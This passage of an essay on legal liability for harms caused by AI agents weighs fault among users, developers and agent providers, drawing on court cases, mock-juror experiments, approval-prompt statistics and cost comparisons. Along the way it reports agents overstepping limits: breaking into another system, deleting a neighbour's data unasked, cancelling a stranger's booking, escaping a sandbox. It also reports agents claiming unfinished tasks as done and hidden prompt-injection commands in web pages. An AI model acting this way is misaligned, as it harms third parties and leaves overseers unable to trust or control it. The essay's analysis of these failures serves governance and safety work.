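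In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case, a technical fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make sales at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the trades should be reversed because the other side had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, found no such knowledge, and held the trades binding. A minority judgment would have asked whether a reasonable trader, knowing the circumstances, would have seen an obvious error. Those programs followed fixed rules, but an AI agent may do something its programmer never considered. IMDA notes that the majority's approach could then let the people who control the agent escape liability because it behaved unexpectedly.

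A person can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The act then counts as if she had authorised it from the start. She can ratify it through conduct, such as keeping the benefit, but she must generally know the important facts and have a real choice about whether to keep that benefit.

Suppose Alice wakes up to find she has a place in the class. If she attends without knowing how the agent got it, she has ratified nothing. If she reads the agent's log and attends anyway, the case against her is stronger, but she could still argue that she ratified only the booking, not the attack on Z. A principal usually can't accept the part of a transaction that benefits her and reject the rest, so the result could depend on whether a court saw the attack and the booking as one transaction or two.

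Andrew told the agent to undo the cancellation, which is close to the opposite of ratifying it. The agent couldn't, so his staying in third place is poor evidence that he approved of how he got there. If the agent also booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed, as some outlets report, keeping those bookings would be better evidence of approval, because he could have cancelled them.

He can still be criticised for apparently leaving the stranger uninformed when he had the flaw reported. Someone who gains from another's loss, however innocently, has a reason to help put it right, and messaging the gym would have taken very little effort. This criticism of his conduct after the cancellation does not make him responsible for the cancellation itself.

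### Following the fault back to people

In *Operational Agency* (2026), Mukherjee, a researcher and company principal, and Chang, a marketing professor, propose that courts examine three features of an AI system as evidence of human fault. The system's goals stand in for intent, the consequences it can predict stand in for foresight, and its safeguards stand in for the standard of care. A court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI agents involved, with arrows showing who influenced whom, and give each arrow a heavy, moderate or light weight.

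Mukherjee and Chang's main example is a user who asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends in renewable energy. CreatorBot launches other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang call this person the naive user and give the arrow from user to agent a light weight, because the request was innocent and used the product as intended. The weight is even lighter if the software never showed that it had launched other agents, because the developer's design then kept the user from knowing. They give the arrow a heavy weight for a sophisticated user, who has read about CreatorBot's aggressive methods and tells it to bypass the access restrictions on a competitor's website.

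The developer's arrow is heavy in both versions because of evidence that Mukherjee and Chang invented for the example. They suppose that the developer rewarded the agent for gathering data quickly and put legal compliance second, that its own tests had revealed the copying, and that it chose a crude blocklist when a better filter was available. Most methods would place fault on the developer given evidence like that. A court that found careful training, clean test results and good safeguards would have to give the developer a light weight, and under the framework's express terms, nobody is at fault where a harm was truly unforeseeable. The framework therefore helps to organise the evidence in a case like Alice's, but it may still turn out that nobody was at fault.

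The framework is more useful for assessing the agent's written reasoning. In the CreatorBot example, the agent writes in its log that copyright infringement is probable and that it is proceeding anyway. Mukherjee and Chang treat such entries as evidence that the developer should have known of the risk. The entries can serve as this evidence even if they don't accurately explain why the agent acted. If Alice's agent had produced similar passages during testing, they would have put Y on notice. An entry written seconds before the break-in is weaker evidence because no human had a chance to read it, although it suggests that an automatic check could have caught the step.

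Mukherjee and Chang also judge a user's fault by what was known, or could have been known, about the particular system. Alice is much like the naive user. Andrew falls somewhere between their two examples. He didn't tell OpenClaw to bypass anything, but it already had a reputation for deleting users' emails and code.

### How mock jurors divide the fault

In the United States, juries often decide how much of the fault belongs to each party. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 199 US residents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant first learned three tests for legal fault: whether the party failed to take reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without that failure, and whether such harm was foreseeable. Participants then each judged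 two of four invented cases, for a total of 398 sets of answers.

Only one of the four cases involves an agent that overreaches. A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website and gives it the password to a server he shares with a neighbour's electronics shop. The server is full, so the system deletes old order data without asking, and most of it belongs to the shop. The neighbour loses $100,000. He had set up the server, left the files unlabelled and ignored two emails recommending a free backup service.

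In the first round, participants could divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI system and the system itself. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed a comprehension check in both cases, 36% gave the system some of the fault in at least one of them. In the deleted-data case, 37% of the answers did. One participant assigned the system 65% because it had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Others gave it a share but added that it could only do what the company had allowed.

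In the second round, the researchers explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three parties. The table shows how three participants who had started from the same division reassigned the system's 15% in another case, about a leaked manuscript.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
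| First round, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second round, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second round, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved all of the AI system's fault to the company. Participant B kept the other parties' shares in roughly the same proportions. Participant C reduced the company's share and blamed the victim and the user more. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when fault moves from the AI system to someone other than the company.

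Of the 97 sets of answers that had blamed the system, 71 (73%) showed leakage in this sense. The extra fault went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17, so the user's share grew in about half of the 97. Much of this was rescaling, as with participant B. When the researchers allowed for rescaling, leakage remained in 26 of 95 sets (27%), and the user's share grew in 16 of those.

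When people can no longer blame the AI system, they don't reliably shift its share of the blame to the company that made it, and they often put some of it on the user. Nguyen and colleagues connect this to the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for the way blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator. Jurors who think "the agent did it" may partly blame a defendant like Alice for what it did once they learn that the agent cannot be liable.

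The experiment is less informative about how much fault such a user would receive. In the deleted-data case, participants in the second round assigned the victim 41% of the fault on average, leaving 59% for the user and the company together. But the researchers had written the victim to be careless, ignoring two warnings about backups, and Z's other customers did nothing comparable. The researchers also told participants that the company could easily have built a feature to ask before deleting files.

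The study also had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI system still included, so some of the shift in blame between rounds may only reflect people changing their minds. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear from lawyers and argue with each other.

In a third round, participants learned rules for converting shares of fault into payments and saw a calculator showing who would pay what. Some of these rules have a sharp threshold, so that a victim who bears half the fault, for example, gets nothing. Few people who knew about such a threshold moved a party's share across it. This happened in 10 of their 258 sets of answers, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned rules without a threshold. Those who crossed it and explained why usually cited a new fact or argument and didn't mention the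 money. One participant cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to be paid, and repeated the explanation from the previous round.

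## Can ordinary users prevent these failures?

In its statement on the gym case, ASD (2026) advised individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority. It also recommended that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly when the agent deals with outside services or other people.

Andrew could have believed he was following the first part of this advice, since booking a gym class sounds low-risk. Narrower access would not have helped either, because his agent did the damage through the one system it needed for the task. Reviewing each step might have prevented the cancellation if the agent had stopped to ask and made clear whose place it was about to cancel.

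Four days before ASD's statement, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would by default no longer ask users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the replacement, a separate automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In October the company said it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic asks users to judge which tasks and environments suit an agent working alone.

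The table covers the precautions from this advice and from earlier cases. None of them stops deliberate misuse, because the person who would have to take the precaution wants the harm.

| Precaution | Against prompt injection | Against overreach | Skill and time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tasks only | Leaves an attacker less to gain | Reduces the likely damage | No technical skill, but the user gives up the agent's help with everything else | A harmless task can lead to a vulnerable system |
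| Narrow access and spending caps | The agent cannot leak or spend what it cannot reach | Same | A few minutes per account, mostly once | A password or token may allow more than the user realises |
| Approving each action | Works if the user recognises the hijacked step | Works if the user sees what the step will do | Seconds each time, many times a day; often requires reading commands | Habit, fatigue and uninformative prompts |
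| Watching the agent work | User can interrupt | User can interrupt | The user's full attention | Harmful steps can take seconds |
| A container or separate computer | Protects whatever stays outside | Same | High; the user must configure each new capability | Does not protect accounts that the agent can use |
| Written limits in the request | Weak, because the attacker's text competes with them | Makes a harmful step less likely | A sentence per task | The model may not follow them |

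### Approval prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; in an earlier post, it reported 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to see whether people would stop a dangerous command when they saw one. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. They refused the command 143 times (13.6%). An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and 110 would have got past both the testers and the check. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came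 after 50 or more other prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product, and the testers had no files of their own to lose, so a person whose family photographs are at stake may read more carefully. But the testers were professionals, the command was clearly dangerous, and a harmful step in real life may look much more ordinary. The result is also relevant to the "reasonable non-technical user" in negligence law. If about six in seven paid testers approve a dangerous command, it would be harsh to call someone like Alice careless for approving one.

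Some of these failures are partly due to uninformative approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and counted user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. For example, a prompt to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the reports all describe damage, they can't show how often a prompt prevented it.

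Many users respond to permission prompts by turning some or all of them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written standing rules to let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

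Experienced users let agents act automatically more often, but they also interrupt them more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. New users stopped the agent in 5% of its turns (the stretches of work between one message and the next), and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic suggests that experienced people replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same study that they don't intervene much more often.

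In either case, the interruptions may have little to do with security. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption also has to come in time, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Checking an agent's work is difficult even for people who are trying to. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six Python programming tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that broke one of the requirements but passed the checks participants could run. Participants had been told that these checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. When they missed it, they were usually confident that they hadn't,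 rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases.

These were programming errors, and the agent did nothing to anyone else's system. But overreach can look much like a silent defect to the user, who gets the result they asked for and sees nothing wrong on the screen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that even software practitioners often understand agents mainly through what they can see. Andrew's errand would not have felt risky, and the study also found that how closely practitioners monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how busy or tired they are.

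An agent's own report is not reliable enough to replace checking its work. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers tested OpenClaw agents for two weeks. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted the report.

To notice a prompt injection, a user may have to read material that most people skip. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 234 adversarial web pages, some of which hid commands in a privacy policy. They also asked 39 people to do tasks on such pages without an agent, and 97.4% consented to the malicious policies. These people weren't supervising an agent, but someone who clicks through a privacy policy addressed to them is unlikely to read closely one that their agent has opened.

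People who skip the fine print avoid some of these attacks because they never read the hidden commands. But an agent gives the fine print about as much weight as the rest of the page. In the same tests, the hidden commands succeeded 66–74% of the time against agents running on several leading models of the time.

Newer agents appear to resist such attacks much better. In a 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the automated check, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable safeguard. These attacks were different from those of 2025, so the results aren't directly comparable. But where the defences worked, they didn't depend on users noticing an attack.

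### Requests and enforced limits

A user who doesn't want to watch the screen can instead write a rule such as "Ask me first", as Alice did without success. The rule is a request to the model, placed in the same text as everything else the agent reads. It makes the model more likely to stop and ask, though the agent may lose it altogether over a long run. If the model requests the tool anyway, the scaffolding doesn't automatically check that request against the rule, so the tool runs unless a separate control blocks it.

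Other limits restrict what the agent can do, whatever text the model generates. If Alice has never given the agent her bank password, the agent cannot log in with it. If her card issuer declines payments over $50, a $500 payment will fail even if an attacker has hijacked the agent.

A user can tell an enforced limit from a request by asking what would happen if the model ignored everything they had written. In IMDA's hypothetical, Alice's card details come with a payment limit. That limit would still hold if the card issuer enforces it, but if it is only a line in the document where she keeps her card number, the model could ignore it.

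Users can easily confuse requests with limits because both may look like settings. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts about OpenClaw, quotes one user who described the configuration as "a set of instructions your agent follows with full permissions". As Shapira and colleagues note, an OpenClaw agent can also edit the files that contain its operating instructions. The agent can therefore rewrite any rule a user puts there.

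Approval prompts and automated checks fall in between. The software holds back the action until a person or an automated check decides whether to allow it, so the protection depends on how good that decision is. Anthropic designed its check to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order, a distinction that Andrew's agent may have missed. In Anthropic's own tests, however, an early version let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The company conceded that the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully.

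Enforced limits can fail too, as PocketOS's overly broad access token and the break-in by Alice's agent show. But an agent has to find a flaw or another password to get past an enforced limit, while it can simply not follow a written instruction.

### When ignoring advice makes sense

Security researchers were debating how much to ask of users long before AI agents existed. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that users are often rational to ignore security advice, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours cleaning up. The average user loses six minutes a year, so advice that takes more than about one second a day to follow would use more time than it could save.

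Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing, in which fraudsters use fake websites to steal passwords. He valued the time of the 180 million Americans then online at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. If each of them spent one minute a day checking web addresses, the lost time would be worth about $16 billion a year. By his estimate, this was about 100 times what phishing cost.

Those figures are out of date, but the method still works. In the earlier illustration, one errand in a thousand includes a harmful step. If the user loses ten hours to each such step, the expected loss is 36 seconds per errand, so a precaution that always worked would be worth up to 36 seconds of the user's time. If the user caught harmful steps as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, reading the approval prompts would be worth about five seconds per errand, or half a second per prompt for an errand with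 ten prompts.

A limit that the user sets once does much better. Ten minutes spent setting up a spending cap works out to about half a second per errand for someone who delegates three errands a day for a year. The cap won't stop an agent from leaking an address book, but it is worth the setup time if it prevents at least one in 65 of the losses.

An average can hide a ruinous loss, so a person who could lose their savings has good reason to be more careful than this calculation suggests. It also considers only the user. Andrew lost almost nothing through his agent's actions, while the stranger lost a place in the queue. Users who protect only themselves will take too little care of other people, whether or not a supplier could have protected those people more cheaply.

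### Precautions that work, and for whom

People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. A plan lets the user object before the work starts, without deciphering each command. Many of those rejections are probably about how to do the job rather than about danger, but they show that people don't approve everything by reflex.

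Supervision can also help with deceptive websites. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants used pages designed to manipulate them, completing eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent. Overseeing the agent helped them avoid the manipulation, although it also narrowed their attention. They nearly always checked when the agent explicitly prompted them, for example before it placed an order.

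Feedback may also help. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out, though practice may explain part of the improvement. Visible failures also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent got one task right in between. A private user whose agent usually succeeds gets few such reminders.

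This evidence suggests that agents should ask people rarely, in words they understand, about steps that matter. IMDA similarly suggests that organisations monitor routine tasks lightly and require human authorisation for significant decisions. But in a consumer product, it is mostly the agent provider who decides which steps are significant.

A user can also set some limits without technical skill. She can leave her email unconnected, keep her bank password to herself and use a card with a low limit. She can have the agent draft messages and then send them herself, but that limit is enforced only if the agent has no permission to send. Each of these limits makes the agent less useful, which is perhaps why people don't set them more often.

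*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* reports that the OpenClaw users it studied generally decided what the agent could access when they installed it, and that they described successful tasks within those limits. One ran the agent on a rented server so it couldn't reach his files. These accounts come from people who chose to post about their setups, so they don't show how often such precautions succeed.

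In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect, which suggests that frequent use of an agent does not by itself teach people to check its work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar gap in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users who seemed to be novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The relevant expertise was knowledge of the subject, and people in other occupations did nearly as well as software engineers. But a model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, and success meant completing the task, whether or not it was done safely. An accountant who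 knows how the books should balance may still not recognise a command that would make them public.

People who install agents themselves need the most security knowledge. Shapira and colleagues explain that, by default, OpenClaw can reach all the files, passwords and services on the personal computer where it is installed. They ran their agents on separate virtual machines instead, where an owner could grant narrower access, such as permission to read a calendar but not change it. Even for this team of AI researchers, configuration was messy and often failed.

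One OpenClaw user complained that the default settings let anyone who found the computer's internet address control the agent. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) also warns of exposed remote interfaces and excessive privileges, and lists students and office workers among those at risk. A student who installs OpenClaw by following an online tutorial and accepts the default settings may not realise she has made any security decisions.

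## Should users or suppliers carry the burden?

Often several parties could have prevented the same loss, so each can blame the others. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, and the agent provider could have required approval for purchases. The user could have refused to let an agent spend money when such agents were commonly known to make mistakes. Even the airline could have checked that a human wanted the ticket.

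Shavit and colleagues argued that at least one person or company should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that somebody has an incentive to prevent it. They did not say who. They hoped society would agree on basic precautions for developers, providers and users, so that after an accident it would be clear who had skipped theirs. Although agents could do little in 2023, Shavit and colleagues warned that existing sandboxes might not hold very capable ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. Norms about reasonable safety practices are still emerging, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

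Without agreed precautions, people argue about whether users or suppliers (here, the model developer and the agent provider) should bear the burden by default.

### Arguments for holding users responsible

The user decides whether to use an agent, what to ask it to do and what to connect to it. Only she knows that the folder she is about to share contains her tax records, or that her assistant doesn't need her bank password. The argument for holding users responsible is that whoever makes these decisions should answer for the results.

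But users choose among options that suppliers designed, and those options can change afterward. *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained* (Pik, 2026) describes a security team that found fourteen outside tool servers connected to its systems. Three had issued updates in the previous week that nobody had reviewed, and one had gained an ability it didn't have when the team approved it. If professionals lose track of their tools, a private user's approval of a tool in March is weak evidence that she accepted what it does in June. The argument from choice works better for permissions whose scope is obvious and stable, such as a bank password.

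Users also get the benefit. If Alice gets her class and strangers bear the loss from the break-in, she has reason to delegate errands that harm other people more than they benefit her. But the company that collects her subscription benefits too, as does the developer that charges the company for the model. IMDA suggests considering how closely the allocation of risk matches the distribution of benefits among these parties. Matching the two would divide the loss among them, and Alice's benefit from one booking is small.

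A third argument concerns moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost. Some members of IMDA's group worried that shifting liability away from end users would give them less reason to use agents responsibly. A user who will never have to pay for damage to strangers may connect all her accounts to an agent to save a little time.

Liability only makes people more careful if they know what to do differently, though. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and the threat of a lawsuit would not have taught them to recognise it. Users also have some reason to be careful even without liability, because their own files and money are at risk. And protection for users doesn't have to be total. A rule could excuse users who took a few simple precautions but still hold them liable if they ignored a specific warning, or it could cap what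 they pay. Either would keep some of the incentive to be careful without exposing users to ruinous liability over a routine task.

Victims also need someone they can find. The person who lost a place in the gym queue cannot tell which company trained the model, but the gym has Andrew's name. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each agent an identifier that leads back to its user. Other parties could demand this identifier before a high-stakes transaction.

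Even if victims can identify the user, she may be unable to pay. Alice may have few savings and no insurance, and the outage at Z could cost more than she owns. An identifier could also name the company behind the agent. IMDA describes an arrangement in which one party, chosen for its finances or its proximity, compensates the victims first and then recovers money from others at fault. Victims would then need to identify only that party, which could be the provider.

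The last argument compares AI agents to employees. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of the person or organisation that deploys them. A company is responsible for mistakes in summaries its human writers produce, so it should be responsible for the same mistakes when software writes them. Otherwise companies could shed liability by replacing people with cheaper software. Air Canada tried to avoid liability after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later withdrew. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost.

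This is persuasive for companies, but a private user is unlike most employers. She can't train or discipline the model, and she didn't choose it from a list of vetted candidates. She may be more like someone who hires a removals firm. The firm picks and trains its crew, and in common-law countries the customer usually isn't liable if the crew carelessly damages a neighbour's car. But someone who installs OpenClaw and writes its standing instructions is closer to an employer than someone who subscribes to a finished assistant.

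Schneier is mostly concerned with companies, but he also discusses the personal shopping agents that Visa and OpenAI are building. He asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer didn't want, and why anyone would trust the system if it won't. Shavit and colleagues also distinguish between professional and private use. They suggest that more responsibility may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses an agent for diagnosis, and more on the company when it sells the agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool.

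### The moral crumple zone

Users can also be blamed simply because they were the last people to use the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, even though they may have had little control over it.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that valve's position. The operators also had no direct gauge for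 the cooling water. They inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse.

Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident wrote that it would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes. But the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and its designers had given the operators misleading instruments. The public still focused mainly on the operators.

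If an approval prompt shows a private user only that the agent will run "setup.py", she knows as little about the danger as the operators knew about the closed valve, but her click makes it look as though she decided. The supplier can then point out that a human approved the step, so the prompt may do more to shift the blame than to prevent the harm.

The comparison with a plant operator doesn't excuse every user. Suppose a user sees the prompt "Delete all 4,000 photos? This cannot be undone" and agrees. She had the information and the time to stop the deletion, so any blame she takes is for her own decision. Unlike a plant operator on a night shift, who has to work with the reactor, a private user can also decline to use an agent.

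### Arguments for holding suppliers responsible

Only the model developer can retrain the model, and only the agent provider can change the default settings for every user at once. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four layers: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails the model works under), the tools (the services it can use), and the environment (where it runs and what it can reach there). Anthropic warns that a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool, or an exposed environment can undo the benefits of good model training. It concludes that security depends on the choices of every party, but doesn't say which party is responsible for which layer.

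Pik assigns responsibility for the model to its developer and for the other three layers to the organisation that deploys the agent, and he presents this as the core message of Anthropic's framework. He compares it to cloud computing, where the provider secures the infrastructure and customers secure what they put there. In 2017, Deep Root Analytics exposed 198 million American voter records because it hadn't turned on the access controls its cloud provider offered.

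Pik is the chief technology officer of Backslash, which sells products for securing those three layers, so he has a commercial reason to tell organisations that they are responsible for them. His division of responsibility also works badly for private users who subscribe to a hosted assistant, since most of the layers may belong to the supplier.

Suppliers also have limited control. According to Shavit and colleagues, a developer can't guarantee how a model will behave for its users. NHI Mgmt Group objects in *AI risk ownership and the developer accountability gap* that making developers responsible separates responsibility from control of the running agent. The objection is fair for an agent that someone has installed at home and connected to their own accounts, but much weaker for a hosted agent, which the provider can observe, restrict or switch off.

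If a supplier answers a complaint about a dangerous default by calling it intended behaviour, the supplier concedes that it controlled the default and could have chosen another. The description may be accurate, since software can work as designed and still be dangerous. A better defence would be that the feature is worth its risks and that the supplier explained them clearly to the people who would bear them.

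Without supplier liability, companies can also use disclaimers to shift every risk to the user, who has the least power to negotiate. IMDA's group thought companies should describe an agent's limits in language users understand, and should not overstate its reliability while relying on sweeping disclaimers.

Schneier reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries, rejecting the company's argument that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court regarded the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities. This reasoning may not apply to agents, because a task that a user gives an agent for her own purposes is less clearly the supplier's activity.

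Agreements about risk can still be useful when both sides have a real choice. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agent makes purchases that a person reviews only once a week. The company can negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within the week. A provider could offer consumers something similar, and some people might prefer a cheaper agent with less protection for their own losses.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's survey of experts supports placing the burden on suppliers, although it covers AI risks in general. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate the responsibility and vulnerability of seven kinds of actor for 24 risks (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts answered in three rounds, and between rounds they could read each other's reasoning and revise their ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, developers of general-purpose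 AI received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Users received at most a moderate rating for responsibility, but a 4 or 5 for vulnerability to nearly all the risks. One expert wrote that assigning responsibility to affected members of the public "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability".

The result partly reflects how Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility. Their definition included an actor's capability to address a risk, and developers plainly have more of that than users. They also didn't ask who should compensate the victim of a particular accident. The experts rated governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly as developers, so many of them evidently thought that responsibility extends beyond users and suppliers.

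Saeri and colleagues also see moral hazard among suppliers. A developer that slows down to make its models safer bears the losses from the delay, while much of the benefit goes to users and the public. Letting suppliers disclaim liability might make them careless, just as protecting users from it might make users careless, and suppliers make decisions for millions of people at once.

### Comparing the cost of precautions

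If the aim is to prevent harm as efficiently as possible, the burden should fall on the lowest-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The following example, whose figures are all invented, shows how to find that party.

Suppose one million users each give an agent ten tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 causes a $2,000 loss. The ten million tasks would cause 100 losses a day, totaling $200,000. If users spend one minute reviewing each task and their time is worth $20 an hour, the reviews cost about $3.3 million a day. Even if users caught every harmful step, they would spend almost $17 for each dollar saved.

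If each user spent five minutes, once, removing one password the agent doesn't need, it would cost about $1.7 million in total. If this prevented a fifth of the losses, it would save $40,000 a day and pay for itself in about 42 days.

It would be reasonable to require users to spend five minutes once on set-up, but unreasonable to require them to watch the agent, because a minute per task comes to about 61 hours a year. A rule that users must be "careful" combines both into one duty.

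The result depends on the assumptions. This table shows what happens to the case for reviewing tasks when one of them changes.

| What changes | Losses per day | Cost of reviews per day | Share of reviewable losses users must prevent to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200,000 | $3.3 million | Impossible |
| One task in 6,000 causes a loss | $3.3 million | $3.3 million | All |
| One task in 1,000 causes a loss | $20 million | $3.3 million | About 17% |
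| Users review only the riskiest 1% of tasks, which cause 90% of the losses | $200,000 | $33,000 | About 19% |

Reviewing every task is worthwhile if users catch every harmful step and more than about one task in 6,000 causes a loss. If they caught only 13.6% of harmful steps, as Anthropic's testers did, the rate would have to be above about one in 800. Larger losses also make review more worthwhile, so an agent that handles house purchases deserves more attention than one that orders groceries.

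The approach in the table's last row takes less of people's attention, but it depends on the provider to pick out the riskiest 1% of tasks.

The provider may also be the lowest-cost avoider for the password. If nobody needs to share it, the provider could stop asking for it, which would be cheaper unless the change cost more than $1.7 million. But one user may need an agent that can read her email and not her bank account, while another needs the reverse, and the provider can't know this in advance. The cheapest solution is then for the provider to ask a clear question during setup and for the user to answer it, so each has a small duty.

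Who bears the loss also affects whether anyone takes the precaution. Removing the password costs each user $1.67 of her time and prevents an average of four cents in losses a day. She comes out ahead after six weeks if those losses would have been her own, but gains nothing if they would all have fallen on strangers, even when the precaution is worthwhile for everyone together. Making users liable for some of the losses could correct this, as could a safer default.

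The same figures help explain why suppliers learn about failures sooner. At ten tasks a day, a user would expect to wait about 27 years for her first loss. A provider that received reports from all its users would have 100 cases by the end of the first day, enough to look for a pattern. But monitoring can intrude on privacy. Shavit and colleagues point out that it may require a provider to keep sensitive records, and that people may censor themselves if they know someone is watching. A provider may also learn very little about an agent that runs on a home computer.

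Suppliers can also spread losses more easily than users can. In the example, about one user in 28 would have a $2,000 loss during a year. If the provider paid for all these losses and raised its prices to cover them, each user would pay $73 a year instead. Most people would probably prefer the $73, though careful users would be subsidising reckless ones. The calculation also assumes that losses arrive steadily. Shavit and colleagues warn that AI systems trained in similar ways can fail in similar ways, so a single fault could cause thousands of losses on the same day. Paying for them all at once could bankrupt a small provider, even one that could easily afford an average of $200,000 a day.

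### How strict liability would work

Under strict liability, a supplier can be liable even if it took reasonable care. The victim still has to show what caused the loss and, under some versions, that the product was defective, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless in training the model or designing the agent.

In Alice's case, Z and the people whose documents leaked could then claim against either the model developer or company Y. Whichever company paid could ask the other for a contribution, based partly on how much control each had. IMDA expects such disputes between suppliers to be slow and technical. But if the law named one company to pay first, the victims wouldn't have to wait for the outcome. Supporters in the group added that strict liability would encourage suppliers to limit what their products do and to build better safeguards.

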